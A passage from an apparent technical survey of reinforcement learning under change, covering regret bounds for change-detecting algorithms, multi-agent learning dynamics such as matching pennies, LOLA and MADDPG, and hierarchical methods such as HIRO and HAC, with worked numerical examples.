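$$t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:t}, \hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-t)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{t+1:n}, \hat\mu_{1:n}),$$

where $\hat\mu_{1:t}$ is the average of the first $t$ results, and so on. The function $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ measures how poorly an average of $y$ explains results that average $x$. It is the sum of $x\ln(x/y)$ for the successes and $(1-x)\ln\big((1-x)/(1-y)\big)$ for the failures. In the experiments DARLING restarts if this exceeds $\ln(n^{3/2}\sqrt{T})$ for some split. Suppose the corridor robot plans 10,000 trips and applies the check to all its trips through A. After 1,000 trips with a success rate of 0.8, it needs about 42 trips at a rate of 0.4 to notice the swap. A constant step size of 0.1 changed the robot's preference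 after 23 trips, but it also made the estimates permanently noisy.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove a lower bound for abrupt changes. With $H$ steps per episode, $T$ episodes and $N$ changes, every algorithm has a regret of order at least

$$\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$$

in some environment. The proof hides one slightly better combination of state, action and step in each fixed segment. There are about $SAH$ combinations to search, and finding the right one is worth up to about $H$ in reward per success. If the better combination raises the chance of success by $\varepsilon$, the agent needs about $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find it. A segment has about $T/N$ episodes, so the agent will usually miss an advantage of $\varepsilon = \sqrt{SAHN/T}$. Missing it costs $\varepsilon H$ per episode, and $\varepsilon H T$ is the bound. MASTER's theorem gives a regret larger by a factor of $H$.

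DARLING's regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but only under two conditions. Random actions must reach every state at every step with at least some fixed probability, or the probing episodes could miss a change. Changes must also be far enough apart for the lists to fill up in between. DARLING does not need the number of changes as an input.

Gerogiannis and colleagues compared the algorithms on ten benchmarks, with 50,000 episodes in each run. In the smallest, a "combination lock", the agent chooses one of two paths and must then pick the right action at every step to reach the end. The reward is 1 at one end and 0.25 at the other, and every change swaps the two rewards. Changes came at random intervals, averaging about 76, 660 or 5,700 episodes in the three versions, so the hardest version averaged 659 changes per run. DARLING earned the most reward in every benchmark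 with abrupt changes and also did well under gradual drift. It took under a millisecond per episode on tabular problems. Almost none of these runs met the separation and reachability conditions.

It is doubtful that detecting changes was what produced these results. The formula for the probing rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{kSAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,\log^2 T},$$

where $k$ is 1 until the first restart. For the combination lock, which has 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, this is one probing episode in about 5,200, or ten in the whole run. But the check cannot fire on a list with fewer than 14 results. Even if 13 results jumped from all zeros to all ones, the statistic would be about 9.0, and the threshold is about 9.3. If the experiments followed the formula as printed, DARLING never restarted on this benchmark, and its lead came from the learner inside it. If random actions led to all ten states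 equally often at every step, a typical list would reach the length at which a check can fire only after about 1.5 billion episodes, much the same as the figure that Gerogiannis and colleagues had held against MASTER. More frequent probing would solve this, but it would cost more reward than the optimal rate allows over short runs.

### What carries over to deep networks

The lower bounds apply to every algorithm, including those that use deep networks. If two actions differ by 0.01 in reward and the better one changes every 10,000 steps, no architecture can get more information about which is better than the rewards contain. However, the bounds describe the hardest environments. In others, such as a hidden-mode MDP, a network that has already experienced the possible conditions may only have to recognise the current one.

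The upper bounds carry over much less well. They depend on the number of states, which is enormous when the state is a camera image. For linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of $d$ known features, the bounds depend on $d$ instead, but a deep network has to learn its features while acting. The reachability condition also fails when there are infinitely many states, since random actions cannot reach each of them with at least a fixed probability. DARLING's linear version requires only that random actions often reach $d$ state-action pairs whose features are linearly independent. It acts at random for its first episodes after every restart to find these pairs. For a benchmark with 7 actions, 10 steps and 10 features, the formula in the theorem gives about 56,000 such episodes, more than the 50,000 in the entire run. The experiments omitted this stage.

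The upper bounds also assume an efficient learner, and the derivation above used a regret of $\sqrt{W}$ in a window of $W$ steps. If a slower learner has a regret of $W^p$ with $p$ above one half, the best window becomes $(T/V)^{1/(2-p)}$, which agrees with the general form of Wei and Luo's theorem. With $T$ a million and $V = 1$, the best window is about 285,000 steps at $p = 0.9$, compared with 10,000 at $p = 0.5$. A slow learner should therefore keep old data longer, even though more of it is wrong. Nobody has established such an exponent for deep reinforcement learning in general, so engineers cannot use these formulas to choose the size of a replay buffer. Restarting a network also discards knowledge that the change may not have affected, such as how to recognise a door.

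*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can imitate MASTER closely enough to have nearly the same regret. The construction uses hidden layers with $T\log_2 T/\varepsilon$ units, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in the imitation. For a million rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 200 million units. The result shows what a large enough network could represent. Its regret bound comes from MASTER, so it depends on the disputed lemma.

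## Other agents that learn

The regret bounds assume that the environment changes independently of what the agent does. If the environment contains other agents that learn, much of the change comes from their learning, which the agent's own behaviour can influence. This change can happen even if the building and its corridors stay the same.

### Markov games

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Like an MDP, it has a set of states and a discount factor, but each agent $i$ has its own set of actions and its own reward rule $r_i$. At each step, all the agents see the state and act simultaneously. The transition rule $P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, the list of all the agents' actions. With one agent, this is an MDP. In a cooperative game, all the agents receive the same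 reward, and in a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss.

The rules of a Markov game are fixed. Change appears when one agent leaves the others' choices out of its description of the world. An agent that does this, and treats the others as part of its environment, is an independent learner. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, derives the transition rule that such an agent experiences. For agent 1 of two, it is the joint rule averaged over the other agent's policy $\pi_2$:

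$$P_1(s'|s,a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2|s)\,P(s'|s,a_1,a_2).$$

The same averaging gives agent 1's reward rule, and with more agents the sum runs over all combinations of the other agents' actions. Because $P_1$ depends on $\pi_2$, it generally changes whenever agent 2 updates its policy, even though $P$ does not.

Suppose a second robot delivers parcels in the same building. A trip through either corridor succeeds with probability 0.8 if the robot has the corridor to itself and 0.4 if it has to share. If the second robot takes corridor A with probability $z$, the first robot succeeds with probability $0.8 - 0.4z$ in A and $0.4 + 0.4z$ in B. While the second robot always takes B, the first succeeds on 80% of its trips through A and 40% of its trips through B. If the second robot then switches to always taking A, the two rates swap, just as they did at trip $\tau$, even though the building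 has not changed.

When other agents learn, an agent's expected return can change even if its own policy and the game stay fixed, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out. For example, the success rate of a robot that always takes corridor A can halve when other robots change their routes. Researchers call this the moving target problem. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), it gets worse the less the agents know about each other's policies. It can also occur inside a single agent if its parts learn at the same time.

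### Fixed, drifting and responsive agents

What the agent faces depends on how the others choose their actions:

| The other agents | The problem for one agent |
|---|---|
| Follow fixed policies that depend only on the state | An ordinary MDP |
| Follow fixed policies with a memory the agent can observe | An MDP whose state includes that memory |
| Follow fixed policies with a hidden memory | A POMDP |
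| Change their policies for reasons of their own | Rules that drift whatever the agent does |
| Learn from what the agent does | Rules that change in response to the agent |

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much memory can matter. Two players each cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player earns nothing. Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does. When the game repeats against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move, the agent faces an MDP with two states, one for each move it may have made last. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating forever yields a discounted return of 30, and defecting forever yields 14. An agent that treated the opponent's moves as given would defect and lose more than half its return. The best policy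 also depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.6$, Garrido-Merchán finds that it alternates between defecting and cooperating, which yields 7.81, against 7.5 for constant cooperation.

If the other agents change regardless of what the agent does, the windows, restarts and tests for change from the previous section still apply. They work much less well if the others respond to the agent. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best reply to the others' policy at each moment, assuming the others would have acted the same whatever the agent did. In the building, suppose both robots are learning and both have settled on corridor A, where each has a success rate of 0.4. Corridor B is free, so each robot's best reply is to move there, but if both move at once, they meet again in B.

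### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which two sensible learners drive each other away from the solution. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In the only Nash equilibrium of this game, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

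Let player 1 show heads with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ and player 2 with probability $\tfrac12 + y$. The coins match with probability $\tfrac12 + 2xy$, so player 1's expected payoff is $4xy$ and player 2's is $-4xy$. Suppose both players improve by gradient steps of size $h$, each moving its own probability in the direction that raises its own payoff:

$$x \leftarrow x + 4hy, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 4hx.$$

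The squares of the two new values add up to $(1+16h^2)(x^2+y^2)$, so every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+16h^2}$. At $h = 0.05$ the factor is 1.0198, and the distance doubles in about 35 steps. The players spiral outward, circling the equilibrium about once every 32 steps. If they start at a distance of 0.1, they reach 0.5 after about 82 steps. By then, at some point in each lap, at least one player shows the same side almost every time.

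A smaller step size only slows this down. At $h = 0.005$, the distance still doubles in about 3,500 steps. Ordinary gradient ascent with small steps climbs a single function, but here there is no single function that both players climb.

From player 1's side this is a bandit in which heads earns an average reward of $2y$ and tails earns $-2y$, so the better action changes twice in every lap. As with steady drift, the variation keeps accumulating. Player 1's gains and losses roughly cancel over a lap, so a plot of its reward would look unremarkable. A better measure is how much a perfect opponent could win per round against player 1's current policy, which is $2|x|$.

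In a zero-sum game, the last policy that training produces may be much worse than the average of all the policies produced along the way. Garrido-Merchán simulates fictitious play, in which each player replies to the frequencies of the other's past moves. After 20,000 steps, each player had shown heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium. But each player's choice was certain at every step, so an opponent who knew the method could have won every round.

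### What happens to the data

Each sample of experience also becomes less useful as the number of learning agents grows. A proof in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses $N$ agents that each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if everyone chooses 1. A simple policy gradient method makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, so a round without reward produces no update. A single round therefore moves the policies in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, which is one in four for two agents and one in 1,024 for ten.

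The remaining rounds give no update, rather than a wrong one. The proposition as printed also differs from its proof in rewarding the team whenever all the agents choose the same action. With that reward, and when each agent is equally likely to choose either action, the true gradient is zero for two or more agents. No direction is then right, so the result holds only for the version in the proof. The result doesn't depend on changing policies, since the agents' probabilities are the same in every round. The difficulty arises because agents that explore separately rarely earn a reward that requires all of them to cooperate.

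When several agents learn at once, old transitions in a replay buffer become misleading as the other agents' policies change, because each transition reflects what they were doing at the time. If the buffer holds 1,000 trips from when the second robot used corridor B, those trips will still make corridor A look better long after the second robot has switched to A.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two corrections. The first is importance sampling, which stores the probability of the others' actions with each transition and later multiplies its weight in training by

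$$\frac{\text{probability of the others' actions under their present policies}}{\text{probability under their policies at the time}}.$$

Suppose the second robot used to take B 90% of the time and now takes it 10% of the time. An old trip on which it took B gets a weight of 1/9, and an old trip on which it took A gets a weight of 9. The weighted average is correct, but it depends mostly on the few trips with large weights. The weights average 1, with a standard deviation of 2.7. With three such robots the weights multiply, and the standard deviation rises to about 23.

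The second correction, called a fingerprint, adds the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration to each agent's observation. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training. This is a form of adding time to the state, and it can work here because the other agents' policies usually change gradually.

Foerster and colleagues tested both fingerprints and importance sampling on battles in the video game StarCraft, with three or five soldiers on each side. Each soldier on the learning side had its own agent, and the game's built-in program controlled the enemy. Fingerprints greatly improved networks without memory, while importance sampling helped only slightly. Replay with no correction did better than no replay in every case, so the benefit of varied old data outweighed the confusion it caused. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory through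 each battle, gained less from the corrections, and nothing in the battles of three against three. The researchers could predict the exploration rate from a recurrent network's internal memory, probably because teammates moving at random are a sign that a battle comes from early in training.

### How hard it can get

The best possible learner does no better in the worst cases. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, consider an agent that plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps against an opponent whose actions it cannot see. Their benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight, played against the same sequence of opponent policies. They prove that in some games the regret is at least of order

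$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\, K\}.$$

In their construction, the agent sees one of two states at each step and picks one of two actions. A secret bit for each step determines which action is right in each state. These bits never change, so one fixed policy would always succeed. But the opponent randomly redraws the states on the winning path for every episode, so the states look like coin tosses to the agent whether its actions are right or wrong. Only the final reward is informative, and it is high only if all $H$ choices were right. For $H = 30$ there are about a billion possible combinations of bits, and each episode tests one.

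Seeing the opponent's actions does not remove the problem. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves a lower bound on regret of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, even when the game has a constant number of states and actions and the opponent never changes its policy. In the proof, the opponent remembers the history and chooses each next state with the probabilities that some POMDP would give after the same history. An agent that could learn to play well against every such opponent could learn every POMDP, and some POMDPs need exponentially many episodes. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, the agent can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ against policies that depend only on the state and step, but the computation can be intractable.

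Tian and colleagues avoid the bound by measuring regret against a lower standard, the minimax value, which is the most that the agent could guarantee against a perfect opponent. Their algorithm's regret grows like $K^{2/3}$. The minimax value can be a weak standard. In an example from Liu, Wang and Jin, the opponent in rock-paper-scissors shows rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second half. Over 1,000 games, the minimax value is 0, but always showing paper would win 500, and a player that noticed the change at once would win nearly 1,000.

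When all the players learn, the usual goal is an equilibrium instead of low regret. A Nash equilibrium is hard to compute in general, even in a one-round game, but linear programming can quickly find a coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player would gain on average by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendation.

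In Markov games this advantage disappears if the policies must be stationary. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of this kind that holds from every state is PPAD-hard. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method for the hardest of them, which include finding Nash equilibria. The result holds for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends it to games in which one player alone controls the transitions.

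If the policies may also depend on the step number, the problem becomes easy. When the rules are known, working backwards from a distant horizon gives an approximate equilibrium, and Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns one from experience in polynomial time. In an MDP, by contrast, letting the policy depend on time gains nothing and only makes the policy longer to write down.

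### Critics that see everyone's actions

Most practical remedies give the learning algorithm more information about the other agents. Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG, an actor-critic method, trains an actor network to choose each agent's actions and a separate critic network to estimate their value. During training, every critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents. Each actor receives only its own agent's observations, so the critics are not needed after training. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

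When the critic takes every agent's action as input, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on any agent's policy. In the building with two robots, a critic given both choices needs only two values, 0.8 for a robot alone and 0.4 for a shared corridor. Neither value changes when the second robot switches corridors, so old trips remain valid data.

Garrido-Merchán objects that this removes only part of the problem, because the joint policy keeps changing. In a task with more than one step, the critic's target includes the value of the next state, which depends on what the others will do there. The actor must also still act without seeing the others' choices. Even if the robot knows that a shared corridor is worth 0.4, it must guess which corridor the other robot will take.

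Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on a task in which a speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target and sends a signal to a listener, which must go there. After 25,000 training episodes, the MADDPG listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the best of five conventional methods. Listeners trained with the conventional methods tended to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. In a chasing game, MADDPG predators caught conventionally trained prey 16.1 times per episode, while conventionally trained predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times.

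A centralised critic needs the other agents' observations and policies during training, which are available in a simulator but usually not on a real street. Lowe and colleagues also had each agent estimate the others' policies from their behaviour, and in the speaker task this worked as well as knowing the true policies. The critic's input also grows with the number of agents. A centralised critic would barely help in their own example of $N$ agents that must all choose 1, because an agent's choice matters only when all the others have chosen 1. It helps more when the other agents only add noise. Suppose 101 agents choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each earns the team a point by choosing 1. The other 100 agents make the total vary with a standard deviation of 5, while an agent's own choice changes it by 1. A critic that receives all the choices can subtract this noise.

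In competitive games, agents can also learn to beat only the opponents they trained against. Lowe and colleagues gave each agent several policies and picked one at random for every episode, so its opponents had to cope with all of them. In a game where an adversary must find a hidden target, adversaries trained this way averaged 5.55 frames at the target against ordinary agents, compared with 4.25 for adversaries with a single policy. Another approach trains an agent to adapt quickly to new opponents, as in the RoboSumo experiments with simulated wrestling robots.

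### Learning rates and shaping

An agent can also change how fast it learns. If one player takes much smaller steps than the other, the faster player has an almost fixed target. In matching pennies this does not stop the spiral, because with step sizes $h_1$ and $h_2$ the growth factor is $\sqrt{1+16h_1h_2}$, which is above 1.

A rate that varies does work. Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed in 2002 that a player should learn slowly while it is winning and fast while it is losing, a rule they called "win or learn fast". In matching pennies, player 1 wins on average while $xy$ is positive and player 2 wins while it is negative, so one player always takes the small steps and the other the large ones. When the steps are small enough to treat the motion as continuous, each quarter of a lap multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

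$$\sqrt{\frac{h_{\text{win}}}{h_{\text{lose}}}}.$$

If each player's learning rate is twice as high when losing as when winning, each quarter lap around the equilibrium multiplies the players' distance from it by 0.71, and a full lap reduces the distance to a quarter. To tell whether it is winning, each player needs some estimate of the reward it would get at equilibrium.

Opponent shaping goes further and takes into account how the other player will learn. The best-known version, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), dates from 2018. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to take one gradient step, from $y$ to $y - 4hx$. Player 1 then maximises $4x(y-4hx)$ instead of $4xy$, and its update becomes

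$$x \leftarrow x + h\,(4y - 32hx).$$

The extra term pulls $x$ back towards zero. Garrido-Merchán works through this example with the payoff $xy$. For $4xy$, by the same calculation, the distance shrinks in the long run by a factor of $\sqrt{1-16h^2}$ per step. At $h = 0.05$ it halves about every 34 steps, whereas ordinary gradient steps double it about every 35. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary gradient learners end up defecting, while shaping can produce cooperation because each player takes into account that its defection will teach the other to defect.

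The benefit of shaping depends on the other player learning as expected. Suppose player 2 is a fixed machine that shows heads 60% of the time, so $y = 0.1$. The best reply is always to show heads, which earns 0.2 per round. With $h = 0.05$, the shaping player stops at $x = 0.25$ and earns 0.1, because it holds back to avoid a reaction that the machine never makes. If an agent instead models the others as machines with a few internal states, its problem becomes an MDP or a POMDP, but this is exact only if the model is right and the others are not learning.

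### Independent learners in cooperative games

However, a good deal of evidence indicates that independent learners often do well. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train agents that each learn only from their own local value estimates. On this popular benchmark of cooperative StarCraft battles, the independent agents matched or beat the leading methods that train a joint value function, with little tuning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that PPO is robust to some kinds of non-stationarity. This is plausible because PPO limits how far each update moves a policy, so teammates change slowly, and it trains on recent data, so there is no large buffer of outdated experience.

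The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes other games difficult, because the teammates share a reward and the enemy is a built-in program that does not learn. If both players in matching pennies earn $4xy$, they both increase the same function, and their strategies no longer spiral. At $h = 0.05$, starting from $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0$, they learn within about 15 steps to show heads every time. The benchmark result is therefore good evidence about learning teammates with a common goal, but weak evidence about learning opponents.

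Even with a common goal, independent learners can settle on a poor solution. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the payoff in the table:

| | Partner: 0 | Partner: 1 | Partner: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent: 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent: 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

While its partner is still exploring at random, an agent earns an average of −3.33 from action 0, −4.67 from action 1 and 1.33 from action 2. Both agents therefore learn to choose action 2, and then neither gains by changing its action alone. They earn 4 each round, although they could earn 10. More data would not help, but optimistic methods can help by raising estimates faster than they lower them.

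Cooperation that the agents have already learned can also collapse. In a stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both go for the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone earns 1, and one who goes for hares earns 3 whatever the partner does. Going for the stag is therefore better only if the partner does so with probability above two thirds. If a partner's policy drifts below that point for a while, a learner that follows its own gradient moves to hares, which gives the partner a reason to do the same. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) studies this collapse in the repeated game and looks for an update rule that preserves cooperation when the partner's policy drifts within a limited range. The agent doesn't know the size of that range, the partner's rewards, or how the partner learns.

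*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies tests for abrupt change to teammates' behaviour. These tests suit a teammate that changes suddenly, for example because it has been replaced. They work much less well for teammates that learn continuously, because their behaviour changes a little with every update, leaving no stable periods to compare.

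Language-model agents raise the same questions. Garrido-Merchán considers two of them negotiating a contract, each with private information and partly conflicting goals. He advises against judging either one by its average return, since an agent may do well only because its partner negotiates badly. Instead, he would play many prompted strategies against each other and analyse the resulting payoff table as a game. The table may leave out an important strategy, however, because nobody has a good description of the strategies such agents can use, a gap he lists among the field's open problems.

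## Skills that change while a higher level learns to use them

An agent that learns on two levels can also change its own learning problem. The lower level learns skills, such as walking to a door, while the higher level learns which skill to use when. As the lower level practises, the same choice by the higher level leads to different results, even if nothing in the building changes.

### Options

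The standard model of a skill is the option, which Sutton and colleagues defined in 1999. An option has three parts: the set of states in which the agent can start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a stopping rule $\beta(s)$ that gives the probability of ending on reaching state $s$. For example, an agent might start an "open the door" option wherever a door is in view, reach for the handle and turn it, and stop once the door is open. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step.

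Options can make planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms in which a third of all moves go astray. When the agent planned with single moves, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round. With eight options, each leading from a room to one of its two hallways, it had a complete optimal policy after two rounds. The goal in that test was a hallway, but when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent that learned with only the hallway options did worse in the long run than one that also had single moves.

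A fixed set of options in an MDP gives a semi-MDP because the MDP and the option together determine the probabilities of each outcome. Suppose for simplicity that option $o$ always runs for $T$ steps. It leads from $s_0$ to $s_T$ with probability

$$\sum_{\text{paths}} \;\prod_{i=1}^{T} \pi_o(a_{i-1}|s_{i-1})\,P(s_i|s_{i-1},a_{i-1}).$$

If the duration varies, each factor also includes the probability of continuing or stopping. The result depends only on the option and the state where it started, so earlier history adds nothing. It is the same every time as long as three things stay fixed:

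- the option's policy $\pi_o$
- its stopping rule $\beta$
- the transition and reward rules of the environment beneath it

An agent that is still learning its options changes the first, and often the second as well.

### A skill that improves with practice

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the room behind a door has a value of 1, and a failed attempt to reach the door gives no reward. At first, the "go to the door" skill succeeds half the time and takes 20 steps, so its value is $0.5 \times 0.99^{20} = 0.41$. After practice, it succeeds 95% of the time in 8 steps, and its value rises to $0.95 \times 0.99^{8} = 0.88$. If another route has a value of 0.6, the higher level should avoid the door at first and prefer it later.

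Old records of the skill delay this switch. If the higher level averages all its results and has already tried the skill 100 times, it needs 70 more tries before the average passes 0.6. With a constant step size of 0.1, it needs 5 more. A network that trains on a replay buffer starts to prefer the door only when about 41% of the buffer's records of the skill were made after the improvement. Until then, the higher level rarely chooses the door, so new records arrive slowly and the lower level gets little practice.

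*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar circle in agents that learn where each skill can start. When a skill fails from some state, the agent becomes less likely to start it there, so the skill gets less practice there. Over time, the set of starting states shrinks. Bagaria and colleagues countered this in 2023 with a bonus for starting a skill where it is most likely to improve.

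### HIRO

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, a method that corrects the old records. Its higher level sets a goal every $c$ steps, specifying a desired change in the positions of the robot's body and joints. The lower level's reward is minus the distance to the target, so it can start learning before the task has given any reward. The higher level learns from the task's rewards.

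Suppose that early in training the higher level set the goal "10 metres east" and a clumsy lower level covered only 4. The stored record pairs a goal of 10 with a result of 4. A trained lower level would now cover the full 10, so the record is misleading. But its actions are roughly what the trained lower level would do if the goal were 4 metres. HIRO therefore changes the goal in the record to 4 and keeps everything else. In general, it picks the goal $\tilde g$ that minimises

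$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \big\| a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \big\|^2,$$

where $a_i$ are the recorded actions, $\mu$ is the current lower-level policy and $\tilde g_i$ is the part of the goal that remains at step $i$. If the lower level explores by adding Gaussian noise to its actions, this goal makes the recorded actions most probable. HIRO compares only ten candidates: the original goal, the movement that actually took place, and eight random goals close to that movement.

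This works because the agent can compute what its current lower level would do in any past situation. Nachum and colleagues also tried importance sampling, which Foerster and colleagues had applied to StarCraft soldiers, but it worked badly because of its high variance. Each weight is a product over steps and joints. Suppose a robot has eight joints, and learning has shifted the average action of each by half the standard deviation of the noise. Over ten steps, the weights then average 1 with a standard deviation of about 22,000.

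Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged "ant", with ten runs of 10 million steps for each task. In Ant Push, the ant has to move a block out of its way, and in Ant Fall it has to push a block into a chasm so that it can cross.

| Task | HIRO | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather (apples minus bombs collected) | 3.02 | 1.92 |
| Ant Maze (success rate) | 0.99 | 0.16 |
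| Ant Push (success rate) | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Ant Fall (success rate) | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The other methods differ from HIRO in many ways, so these gaps do not measure the value of relabelling. When Nachum and colleagues removed only the relabelling, HIRO still did fairly well, and relabelling clearly helped only in Ant Push and Ant Fall. They also tried training the lower level for 2 million steps and then freezing it, which makes the higher level's problem stationary. This beat HIRO in Ant Gather but did worse in the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needs different movements at different stages.

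### Hierarchical Actor-Critic

At about the same time, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) developed Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. Each level above the lowest chooses a state for the level below to reach within $H$ attempts. They point out that the lower level's exploration also makes its results vary, even between updates to its policy. They therefore train each level as if the levels below it were already optimal, because the transition rule under an optimal lower level does not change.

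HAC imitates an optimal lower level by rewriting the records. If the higher level chose state A and the agent ended up in B, the record lists B as both the choice and the result, as it would if the higher level had chosen B and a perfect lower level had reached it. The higher level's reward is −1 for each choice that does not reach the final goal and 0 for one that does, regardless of the path. In the door example, a failed attempt that ends at a window is recorded as a successful attempt to reach the window. These records contain no failures to reach the door, so the estimate for choosing it stays the same while the skill's success rate rises from 50% to 95%.

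However, the higher level then learns nothing about states too far to reach in $H$ attempts, and it may wrongly give them high values. HAC therefore tests some of the higher level's choices. During a test, the lower levels act without exploration noise, and if they miss the chosen state, HAC stores the original choice with a penalty of $-H$. Suppose the route through the door is worth −3 according to the rewritten records, $H$ is 20, and one record in ten comes from a failed test. The estimate is then $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times (-20) = -4.7$, so the agent prefers a longer route worth −4 that the lower level can already follow. As the skill improves, the tests stop failing and the estimate returns to −3.

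Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels in grid worlds and on simulated robots, including a pendulum, a robot arm and an ant. Agents with more levels did better in every task. Two-level HAC also clearly outperformed HIRO on the pendulum, the arm and an ant reaching task. But HAC, unlike HIRO, stores copies of its records in which a state the agent reached is relabeled as the goal. This guarantees some examples of success even when rewards are rare, so the comparison does not show which way of handling a changing lower level is better.

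### Limits of both repairs

*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) argues that HAC's rewritten goals fit the past lower level rather than the current one. This mismatch matters less if the lower level eventually becomes nearly optimal, because HAC's records describe that final stage. If it never does, only the test penalties correct the estimates. Rewriting also makes lucky outcomes look repeatable, so if a gust of wind blows a robot to B, the record shows B as a state the robot can reach on purpose.

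Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, identify a problem with each method. HAC requires rewards that do not depend on the path. If two lower-level policies reach the same place but collect rewards of 1 and 10 on the way, rewriting the goal does not make their records interchangeable. HIRO can handle rewards that depend on the path, but when it changes a goal from 10 metres to 4, the record no longer directly trains the estimate for 10 metres, which the higher level may still choose.

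HTB learns values at every step instead of once per goal. The value depends on the state, the goal, the action and the number of steps until the higher level chooses its next goal. Given a state and an action, the next state depends only on the environment, so recorded steps stay valid when the lower level changes. MADDPG uses the same idea by giving its critics every agent's action as input. To evaluate a goal, HTB uses the action that the current lower level would take.

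In Liu and Jing's experiments, HTB succeeded on Ant Fall 32.8% of the time and HIRO 9.6%, averaged over five runs of each. On Ant Push, HTB succeeded 14.0% of the time and HIRO 0%, but the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero. Nachum and colleagues had reported 66% for HIRO on Ant Fall after the same number of steps. They counted the best policy from each run, which may explain part of the gap, but HIRO's low score in Liu and Jing's experiments makes it unclear whether HTB would beat a well-tuned HIRO.

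### Different learning speeds and fixed skills

Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two levels can learn together and still converge if the higher level learns much more slowly, with the ratio of its step size to the lower level's shrinking to zero. The lower level then has time to adapt to nearly fixed goals, and it stays close to its best while the higher level learns. In their experiments, the lower level's step size was about 19 times the higher level's at the start, and by their formula it would be about 56 times as large after a million updates. Speeding up the higher level made learning faster at first, but making it too fast kept the agent from reaching the best policy.

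The theorem assumes finite tables and data from the current policies, so it does not apply to HIRO or HAC, which use replay buffers. The policies also converge only to a Nash equilibrium, so, as in the stag hunt, a different pair of policies might be better for both levels.

Many researchers avoid the problem by training the levels separately. Klissarov and colleagues describe methods that learn skills from recorded data and then keep them unchanged, and others that use a language model to supply the skills. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a lower level with no learnable parameters and proves that the higher level's transition and reward rules stay fixed. They stay fixed when all the agents' choices are treated jointly, but not for a single agent learning independently. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*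 (2025) describes a method that continues to train its skills but limits how much each skill's training depends on the higher level and the other skills.

### When the environment changes too

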